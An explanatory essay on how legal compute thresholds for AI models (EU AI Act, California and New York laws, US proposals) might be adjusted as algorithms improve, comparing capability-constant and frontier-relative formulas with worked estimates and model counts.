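# Adjusting AI compute thresholds as algorithms improve: automatic indexing or negotiated updates

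## Compute thresholds, algorithmic progress and enforcement by chips

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty or technical restriction applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States use such thresholds to identify the most powerful models. The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 arithmetic operations, counted over a model's entire training. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included the higher figure, on 30 October 2023, and the EU's Parliament and Council reached their final agreement on the AI Act, which included the lower one, that December.

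Since then, developers have found ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. This fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance is called algorithmic progress, and it means that a threshold fixed in 2023 marks a higher level of capability in 2026. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the requirement halves every year. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 would then match one trained with 8×10^25 in 2023. The newer model's effective compute would be 8×10^25, which is its training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year, here 2023. A developer in 2026 could also match what 10^25 operations achieved in 2023 using only 1.25×10^24, far below the European threshold.

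### Training compute and how to estimate it

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers stored in a format that allows fractions. The total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s running at peak speed.

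There are two standard ways to estimate the total, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out both. One works from the design of the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numeric values that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. Hence:

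training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13, or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well below the American one. This is close to the 4.06×10^25 from a fuller calculation that allows for the extra computation very long texts require. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula counts only their "active" parameters, the ones used for each token.

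The other estimate works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is typically between 20 and 60 per cent in language-model training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster performs about 5.7×10^23 FLOP a day and would take about 67 days to reach 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is plausible, since large training runs usually last two to four months. But an outsider who knew only the number of chips and these usual ranges could say little more than that the total was between 1.7×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP. That would show that the model exceeded the European threshold, but not whether it exceeded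 the American one.

The two methods agree fairly well when better information is available. Erben and colleagues report that, for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both calculations, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

Deciding which operations to count is the harder problem. A recital of the AI Act includes pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), fine-tuning (later training on narrower data) and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the evidence linking compute to performance is based on it and fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent more compute. Erben and colleagues would count whatever directly updates the final model's parameters. This would exclude generating reusable synthetic data, although they concede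 that the recital supports including it.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that ignored the search would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Developers of language models have begun to use related methods, so a loose definition of what counts could distort the total far more than an error in either formula.

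### Why laws use training compute

Compute thresholds are appealing largely for practical reasons. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and its dataset, so a duty can apply before the model exists. Outsiders can also check the figure roughly, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model's design. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

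Compute thresholds depend on a link between compute and capability. That link comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. Useful abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3, where early versions scored close to zero and performance then jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but a regulator may care about what that scoring measures, which is whether a model gets the whole answer right.

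Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to dodge, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it generally gets a weaker model. This holds for a given architecture and training algorithm. Once algorithms improve, the developer can stay under the threshold without getting a weaker model. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual technical progress rather than evasion, which seems right about the motive, but the effect on the threshold is the same.

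Training compute is a rough proxy for capability even at a fixed date. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Some of these improvements need very little compute. When the Allen Institute for AI tuned its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, it used about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original training compute, and the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Newer models also use compute to reason while they answer, which training compute doesn't include. For reasons like these, Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve as a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention. Safeguards would then be chosen based on closer tests.

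### Larger runs, cheaper hardware and better algorithms

AI models grow more capable each year for several reasons at once, and discussions of thresholds often run the reasons together.

The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. This growth puts more models above a fixed threshold, but it does not change how capable a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is.

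A dollar buys more operations than it used to, partly because chips use shorter number formats. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed, and Erben and colleagues note that a model trained in 32-bit format does only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit format with the same number of operations. Cheaper operations let more developers reach the threshold but barely change what each operation achieves.

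Better algorithms do change it. Of the three trends, only this one alters what a given number of training operations can achieve, and so only this one makes a fixed threshold drift in meaning. (How fast it happens is a matter of dispute; research from before mid-2024 put the gain at the equivalent of a doubled compute budget every nine months.)

If a developer's budget stays constant for a year while the price of an operation halves and algorithms become twice as efficient, the same money buys twice the training compute and four times the effective compute. To keep marking the same capability, the threshold need only fall by half, because only the algorithmic gain reduces the number of operations required. Someone who watched only the budget and the results would see a fourfold gain and might conclude that the threshold should fall to a quarter of its value.

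The distinction matters legally because *Article 51* of the AI Act lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" together as grounds for amending the EU's threshold. The two can justify opposite changes. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, since more capable models then fall below it. They also see a reason to raise it, because as algorithms improve and computation gets cheaper, less wealthy developers come within its scope, and both the burden on them and the cost of oversight grow.

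### The numbers in law

The table gives the main thresholds and their status in December 2026.

| Instrument | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notice of training plans to the federal government, reports on the security of the model and on safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
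| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, also a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release, incident reports within 72 hours; for large developers, also a published safety framework and registration | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
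| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 operations | Model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, in tiers by size of developer | Bill, under revision |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and hence poses systemic risk. The Commission can also decide to put a model below that threshold in the same class. Article 51 still contained the original figure in September 2026.

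According to Heim and Koessler, the American order required companies to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to explain how they protected the model weights (the trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

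The number remains in California and New York law. AGORA's archive copy of the enacted California text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The same words appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the definitions section of the RAISE Act. New York adopted California's thresholds in an amendment that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Both states impose the heavier duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

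California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York opened its registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains which of New York's duties apply to all frontier developers and which apply only to large ones.

The federal bill would apply the same threshold nationally, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises the bill's requirements. The bill is still pending. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November so that it would not override stricter state laws.

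Because the EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and the California and New York threshold is 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8×10^25, falls under the EU's presumption but is not a frontier model in either state. The EU's text mentions only floating-point operations, while the state laws also count integer operations. A developer that moved much of its training to integer arithmetic might therefore lower its European count without changing its American one.

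### Enforcement by chips

All these laws depend on developers to count their operations and on officials to check the result. Some researchers propose building the check into the hardware with a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a tamper-resistant unit attached to an AI chip that would check or enforce agreed rules, which could include a limit on training compute. The units would have to pool their counts, since a single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.3×10^22 FLOP in a year and would need some 800 years to reach 10^25. FlexHEG remains a proposal, and none of the laws in the table relies on it. The nearest commercial measures concern chip location. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Chip enforcement would make an outdated threshold more of a problem, because a chip would apply the threshold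 it held until someone with the authority replaced it, while an official can still ask questions about a model just under the threshold.

### Ways of changing the number

One way to update a compute threshold is by formula. A capability-constant formula would lower the threshold as algorithms improve, so that it kept marking the same level of capability. A frontier-relative formula would set it at a fixed fraction of the largest known training run, so it would rise as runs grow. Either formula needs a published index from which to compute the new threshold, and an institution that collects the data behind it. Legislators can instead let a regulator change the number, as the EU has done with the Commission, or the legislators or states that set the number can renegotiate it among themselves. A more radical proposal is to replace training compute as the trigger with something else, such as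 tests of what a model can do or the size of the company that develops it.

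## The case for a formula that lowers the threshold to hold capability constant

A falling threshold makes most sense when lawmakers have a particular danger in mind. Suppose they want to catch any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Suppose also that, with 2023 methods, a model needs about 10^25 training operations to give that help. If better algorithms later cut that number by two-thirds, a model trained with the smaller number is just as dangerous, and more people can afford to train one. A law that kept its threshold at 10^25 would miss models that lawmakers meant to cover. To keep covering them, the threshold has to fall as fast as the number of operations needed.

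Officials could lower the threshold by hand, but they would have to revisit it often. Heim and Koessler thought that the US government should check whether its threshold needed updating at least every couple of months. The EU's threshold was the same in September 2026 as in December 2023. A fixed threshold loosens a little each year as algorithms improve, and developers who benefit from that have a reason to resist any change. With a formula, legislators agree once, and the threshold then falls without further action on a set date by a published rate, much as some pensions rise with a price index. If the rate is published early enough, developers can also work out whether next year's training runs will be in scope.

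### The formula at three rates of progress

The capability-constant formula is:

T(t) = T0 / g^t

Here T0 is the threshold in the base year, t is the number of years since then, and g is the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. A g of 3 means a given level of performance takes a third as many operations each year as the year before. If g varies, the formula divides T0 by each year's factor in turn.

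The formula is equivalent to a fixed threshold in effective compute. A model trained with C operations is in scope if C > T0 / g^t, which is the same as C × g^t > T0, where C × g^t is the model's effective compute relative to the base year. So a legislator can write "10^25 operations, falling by a factor of g each year" or "10^25 operations of effective compute, base year 2023", and the same models will be in scope.

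Researchers disagree widely about g, and the result is very sensitive to it. The table starts from 10^25 in December 2023 and assumes a constant rate. The last column assumes 40 per cent utilisation of eight Nvidia H100 chips, the number in a typical server.

| Yearly factor g | Threshold in December 2026 | When it falls below 10^23 | Time to reach the December 2026 threshold on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
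| 1 (no progress) | 10^25 | Never | 99 years |
| 3 | 3.7×10^23 | Early 2028 | 3.7 years |
| 6 | 4.6×10^22 | Mid-2026 | 5.5 months |
| 16 | 2.4×10^21 | Mid-2025 | 9 days |

The 10^23 in the third column comes from the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025. The Commission treats a model as probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that this is only "an indicative criterion" and that an earlier working paper had proposed 10^22.

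At 3x a year, the systemic-risk threshold would still be nearly four times the Commission's 10^23 figure in December 2026. At 6x it would be less than half that figure, and at 16x about a fortieth. At the two faster rates, the heaviest duties would start at a lower number than the one that suggests a model is general-purpose. Since only general-purpose models can be in the systemic-risk class, the 10^23 figure would act as an informal floor. The Commission could lower both thresholds together, although it raised the general-purpose one between the working paper and the final guidelines.

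### Developers who beat the average

A single published g describes the field as a whole, but each developer has its own methods and keeps many of them secret. Suppose the index puts g at 3 but one company's algorithms improve sixfold a year. After three years, the threshold would be 3.7×10^23 operations, and the company could train a model just under it. At the company's own rate of progress, that model's effective compute would be 8×10^25, eight times what the law was meant to allow without oversight. A company whose methods had not improved would fall under the law with a much weaker model than the law was meant to cover.

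An efficiency-adjustable reporting threshold is meant to close this gap. Regulators would decide which level of capability poses higher risks and estimate how many operations standard methods need to reach it, say 10^26. Developers using standard methods would have to report if they exceeded that number, and developers with better methods would have to report if they reached the same capability with fewer operations. As those better methods spread, regulators would lower the estimate for everyone.

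A threshold based on effective compute would track capability more closely but be less practical. Heim and Koessler rate effective compute above training compute for tracking risk, and expect it to need less frequent updating. They rate it lower for ease of measurement and resistance to evasion. Before training, a developer can only forecast a model's effective compute, because the calculation depends on how well the finished model performs. If the measure relies on a benchmark, the developer can make the model do badly on it. An outside check may also require the company to reveal how far its algorithms have advanced. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 not to use effective compute for the time being, though they thought a standard measure could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

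A uniform formula avoids some of these problems. The regulator announces g in advance, so the developer still only has to count operations and compare the total with the threshold. Someone must still choose whether to measure g by prediction error, which is a poor indicator of dangerous abilities, or by practical tests, whose scores can jump.

The case for lowering the threshold is much stronger where the law requires safeguards than where it only requires developers to report to a regulator. A model that can help make a weapon needs protection against misuse and theft even when it is far from the frontier, and the EU requires such protection through its duties to mitigate risk and secure the model. For a rule that only requires reporting, there is a good argument against adjustment. Complex rules are harder to enforce, and a reporting rule achieves most of its purpose if it covers the most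 powerful models of the day, whatever they can do. The regulator learns little from a tenth model that is only as capable as the first nine.

### Effective compute in company policies

All current legal thresholds count raw operations, so practical experience with effective compute comes from developers' own safety policies. Heim and Koessler thought companies were best placed to use it because they already have the tools and knowledge to measure it accurately, while regulators lack standard methods and have limited access to the models.

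Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used effective compute to decide when to test a model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model's effective compute was at least four times that of the last model to have had one. A fourfold increase meant an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what four times the training compute would have brought. Anthropic planned to track this on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, and called the method "an open research question". Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements would also trigger an assessment. Anthropic counted those in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

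The fourfold trigger did not hold capability constant, because its starting point rose each time Anthropic assessed a stronger model. Another clause in the same policy came closer to doing so. If a model required a higher standard of security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company promised not to train others of comparable or greater capability, and it defined "comparable" as at least equal effective compute. Anthropic therefore could not have avoided that limit by training a new model with a more efficient algorithm.

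In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Heim and Koessler cite OpenAI's 2023 policy as another in which effective compute could help decide when to test.

Anthropic and Google have since moved to other triggers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Effective compute is no longer a trigger, but the idea still appears in a footnote on what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. In the footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally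 grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup", so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) calls for a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Google reassesses later versions if a material gain in performance could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable, and it judges such gains from benchmarks and from features such as the model's size.

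Anthropic's first policy required tests to show that a model would still be safe after a further sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to show this, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. Forecasting what more effective compute would bring is harder than measuring how much a model already has. But the two problems are closely related, and Anthropic struggled despite having full access to its own models. This counts against a law that would require every developer to calculate its own effective compute. A uniform formula is less exposed to this difficulty, because it needs only one rate for the whole field.

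### Old models, small developers and ordinary hardware

If applied carelessly, a falling threshold would cover older models that have become no more capable. A model trained with 10^24 operations in December 2023 used a tenth of the threshold at the time. If the threshold fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop below 10^24 early in 2026 and the model would come into scope. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each model with the threshold in force when its developer trained it. European law already treats models differently by date. According to Orrick, those on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

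An exemption based on a model's date needs a rule for old models that someone later improves. One possible test comes from the Commission's guidelines, under which a company that modifies another company's model usually counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. But this test would miss improvements that use little compute, such as the tuning of Tülu 405B, so new methods could make an old model much better without ending its exemption.

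The effect on small developers is a harder problem. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, and again at 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. If the threshold fell sixfold a year, reaching its December 2026 level would cost about $64,000, which many university groups and start-ups could afford. A compute threshold was attractive partly because it spared them. Heim and Koessler call this conflict between catching capable models and sparing poorer developers a possible "regulatory dilemma".

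Lawmakers could exempt small firms from the heavier duties, as California and New York do with their revenue test. But if the capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, that exemption would free some of the models the formula was meant to cover from those duties. A rule that better fits the formula's purpose would require every developer above the threshold to notify the regulator, and impose expensive obligations only on those whose models did badly in closer tests.

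Eventually even notification becomes unworkable. If algorithms kept improving 6x a year, the threshold would fall to about 3.6×10^19 by December 2030, and a single H100 could reach it in 25 hours. A regulator would then have to watch almost everyone with a modern AI chip, though nobody knows whether algorithms can improve at that pace for seven years. A threshold that covers nearly every training run would no longer help the regulator decide which runs to examine. A defender of the formula can correctly reply that the danger would really have spread that far by then, and that a higher threshold would only hide it.

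The usual answer is a floor below which the threshold cannot fall. With a floor at 10^23 operations, the formula would stop lowering the threshold on the dates in the table. The rule would then not cover any dangerous capability that developers could reach with fewer operations, and governments would have to deal with it by other means, such as controls on the materials for making weapons.

### How fast the number has to fall

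The formula holds capability constant, but lawmakers care about risk, which can change even when capability doesn't. Software companies may use AI to find and repair the flaws that attackers would exploit, and institutions may get better at handling emergencies. A model that was alarming in 2023 may then do less harm in 2026. Heim and Koessler conclude that algorithmic progress sets only an "upper limit" on how quickly a threshold needs to fall to keep marking the same level of risk. Depending on how society changes, the right threshold might fall more slowly, stay where it is or rise.

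A second factor can represent this. Let a be the yearly growth in the effective compute that society can tolerate without closer oversight. The formula becomes:

T(t) = T0 × (a / g)^t

If a is 1, society has not adapted and the threshold falls at the full rate. If a equals g, adaptation keeps pace with algorithmic progress and the threshold stays fixed. With g at 6 and a at 2, the threshold falls by a factor of three each year and reaches 3.7×10^23 in December 2026, eight times what it would be without the allowance.

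But the upper limit holds only while a is at least 1. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that AI may help attackers more than defenders, and that the number of malicious users may grow. Either change could push a below 1, and the threshold would then have to fall faster than algorithms improve. Improvements made after pre-training also matter if g leaves them out. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for such future improvements, which here would mean starting from 10^24.

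Nobody publishes an estimate of a, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it the way researchers try to measure g. Setting a at 1 is cautious, and setting it higher means judging how well hospitals, software companies and police forces are coping. Legislators could judge this every few years and let the formula run in between. That would still take far fewer decisions than revising the threshold by hand. Heim and Koessler would also let regulators override an automatic threshold as they learn which models are risky.

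## The case for a formula that raises the threshold with the largest training runs

A regulator with a small staff can examine only a few models closely each year. If the threshold exists to choose those models, it should pick out the most advanced ones, since they are the most likely to have previously unseen dangerous abilities. The most advanced models use more training compute every year, so a threshold that stays fixed or falls will cover a growing number of models that the regulator already understands, leaving it less time to examine the new ones.

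The AI Act offers some support for this view. A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler read this as a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. They argue that if legislators had meant the most advanced models on a particular date, they would have specified it for legal certainty. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which put the EU's threshold at its lower edge. On their reading, the threshold should have risen since then.

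### The formula and its result

The frontier-relative formula is:

T(t) = f × M(t)

Here M(t) is the largest known training run up to time t, and f is a fixed fraction. If f is 1, the threshold covers only models that equal or break the record. Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run (f = 0.1), which would also cover models close behind the leader.

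Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, its 2025 model. A threshold set at one tenth of that would be 5×10^25 FLOP, which is five times the EU's threshold and half the American one. It would also be about 135 times the 3.7×10^23 FLOP that the capability-constant formula gives for December 2026 if algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve sixfold a year, it would be almost 1,100 times the formula's result.

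Both calculations are correct, and better data would not make their results agree. The capability-constant formula covers models as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers in 2023, while the frontier-relative formula covers the models nearest to today's leader, so the choice between them depends on what the law is for.

The gap also widens quickly. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, used about 5×10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used ten times as much about 19 months later, an increase of slightly more than fourfold a year. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, the effective compute of a model at the threshold grows twelvefold a year.

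### Why better algorithms pull in both directions

Better algorithms do not by themselves settle the case for a lower threshold, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) show in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They look at what developers get for their money, which improves when chips get cheaper or algorithms get better. Training a model to classify the images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

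When cost falls like this, more developers can afford a model of a given quality (the access effect), and a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups of developers: companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, firms with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with small ones. For simplicity, they assume that each group's spending stays constant and that all three benefit equally from new methods. The heavy spenders are the first to reach a dangerous capability, X. The moderate spenders reach X later, but by then the heavy spenders may have a more dangerous capability, Y. Eventually, even individuals can train a model with X.

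For example, suppose the three groups can afford 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 operations, X initially takes 10^26, and algorithms improve threefold a year while prices stay the same. The middle group reaches X after about two years and the smallest after about four. By then, the leaders' effective compute has grown a hundredfold.

Improvements in algorithms create reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Through the access effect, existing capabilities spread to developers whom the law doesn't cover, which is a reason to lower it. Through the performance effect, capabilities the regulator has never seen will appear first among the leading developers, which is a reason to raise it.

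It is uncertain how far ahead the leaders will stay. They have increased their spending much faster than other developers and keep some of their best methods secret, so their lead may be larger than in the simple model. But performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can add almost nothing. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes modelling in which each extra dollar of compute brings less improvement, so that "meek" models with modest budgets gradually approach the best ones. If that happens across most tasks, a threshold at one tenth of the largest run will separate models that barely differ in ability.

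### How many models each threshold would cover

A rising threshold is attractive in practice because it would keep the regulator's workload steadier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028.

They first assumed that the total compute available for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast and the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch's database, where models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically account for about 90 per cent of training compute.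 Finally, they ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the most uncertain inputs, such as the share of compute that goes into the largest run.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The first two rows count all models released by the end of each year, and the last row counts only that year's new models.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
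| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

In April 2025, Epoch counted about 30 public models above the European threshold of 10^25 and two above the American threshold of 10^26. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 are more than double the first count and twelve times the second. For 2028 alone, the median forecasts are for about 48 new models above 10^25, but only 15 within a factor of ten of the largest run.

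These counts are rough. Epoch's database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. But the counts cover the whole world, and the EU would not regulate a model offered only in China. Erben and colleagues also forecast the number of models above 10^25 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with intervals ranging from 25 to 2,007 models.

The steadiness of the bottom row is somewhat suspect, because Kumar and Manning's method largely guarantees it. They assume that the sizes of models relative to the year's largest will follow the historical pattern, so growth in total compute makes the runs bigger without changing how many are close to the largest. The actual numbers of models within a factor of ten of the year's largest were 7, 19, 16 and 11 in the years from 2020 to 2023. For 2024, the median estimate is 31, because the largest run in the database that year,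 OpenAI's GPT-4o, used only about a tenth of all training compute and so wasn't far ahead of many others.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within its 90 per cent interval. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so the check provides only limited support. Still, the conclusion that a fixed threshold will cover many more models each year doesn't depend on the details of their method, because it follows from almost any continued growth in compute.

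### Uncertain planning, strategic disclosure and efficient rivals

Erben and colleagues share the aim behind the frontier-relative formula. They recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they think tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as algorithms improve. They would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 because they believe 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They expect the threshold to need regular increases of four- to fivefold a year if training runs keep growing as they have.

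Kumar and Manning nevertheless have three objections to tying the threshold directly to the largest run, and lean towards letting a standing regulator adjust it. The least serious seems to be that developers could not plan with confidence, since no company knows how large its rivals' next runs will be. The size of the largest run to date can only increase, so the threshold never falls unless someone corrects an earlier estimate, and an unexpectedly large run by a rival can only release a developer from duties. They also describe a version in which the regulator fixes the threshold for three months at a time. Training can take up to six months, so the law would have to specify which date counts, and the day training starts would be an obvious choice.

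Another objection is that leading companies could reveal or withhold the size of their runs to move the threshold. Honest errors would also matter, because a single model would set the threshold and developers seldom publish their training compute. If the estimate for Grok 4 were too high by a factor of two, the threshold would be too. Erben and colleagues suggest that a formula based on the general trend among frontier models would be more robust.

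Their most important objection is that the formula does not account for algorithmic efficiency. If a company found a way to match the leader's model with one twentieth of the compute, its model would be among the most advanced in the world but would fall below a threshold set at one tenth. Erben and colleagues cite the V3 and R1 models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as recent examples of strong performance from less compute. This objection is damaging because it applies even if one accepts the formula's purpose. The formula is meant to identify the most advanced models, but it would miss those whose developers had improved their methods the most.

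### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly had a rule whose reference point moved with the best freely available model rather than the largest training run. In January 2025, the Department of Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of powerful models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies would need authorisation to send the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more to many countries. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if their training had used more than 10^26 operations.

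The second exemption would have grown each time a developer released a stronger open-weight model. There is little point in stopping the export of a closed model when anyone abroad can download a better one. But the effective threshold would have depended on the choices of a few companies. If Meta or DeepSeek had released a model as strong as the best closed ones, the controls would have covered almost nothing.

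The department never tested this in practice, because it announced that it would not enforce the rule two days before companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the department formally rescinded the rule with a new one that took effect on 19 November 2026 and also removed the control on model weights.

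### Dangerous models below the threshold

The main weakness of a rising threshold is that models with capabilities once judged dangerous drop out of scope, and this can happen quickly. Suppose the largest run to date produces the first model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the threshold starts at one tenth of that run's compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the largest runs grow fourfold, then after about 11 months the threshold will exceed the compute needed to match that model, and a developer can train an equally dangerous one without coming under the law. A threshold fixed at its starting level would allow this after about two years.

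The first model would fall below the rising threshold after about 20 months, unless the law kept models in scope based on when their developers trained them. Gemini Ultra is already at the threshold, because its training compute of 5×10^25 FLOP is exactly one tenth of Grok 4's. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, is below the threshold.

The formula would be very hard to defend as a way of holding risk constant, because it would be safe only if society could tolerate twelve times as much effective compute each year without closer oversight. Its supporters don't need to claim this, because they see the threshold as a way of finding new dangers and expect other rules to deal with familiar ones. Erben and colleagues, who take this position, accept that capabilities will spread to cheaper models. They would still use other regulatory tools first and lower the threshold only as a last resort,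 because lowering it could bring in many old systems.

Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that overseeing the heaviest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should use that time to prepare. Governments could require leading developers to share warnings, invest in defences, and limit irresponsible actors' access to compute. Those developers' models could help with defence, though perhaps not in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage.

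This division of labour is reasonable, but the formula doesn't ensure that the other rules exist. The threshold rises after each record run whether or not hospitals have better defences or DNA suppliers screen their orders. In the example above, governments would have 11 months to prepare. The EU can partly remedy this because the Commission has the power to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But if "high impact" always means matching the most advanced models at the time, the Commission may struggle to use that power against a model that only matches the leaders of two years earlier.

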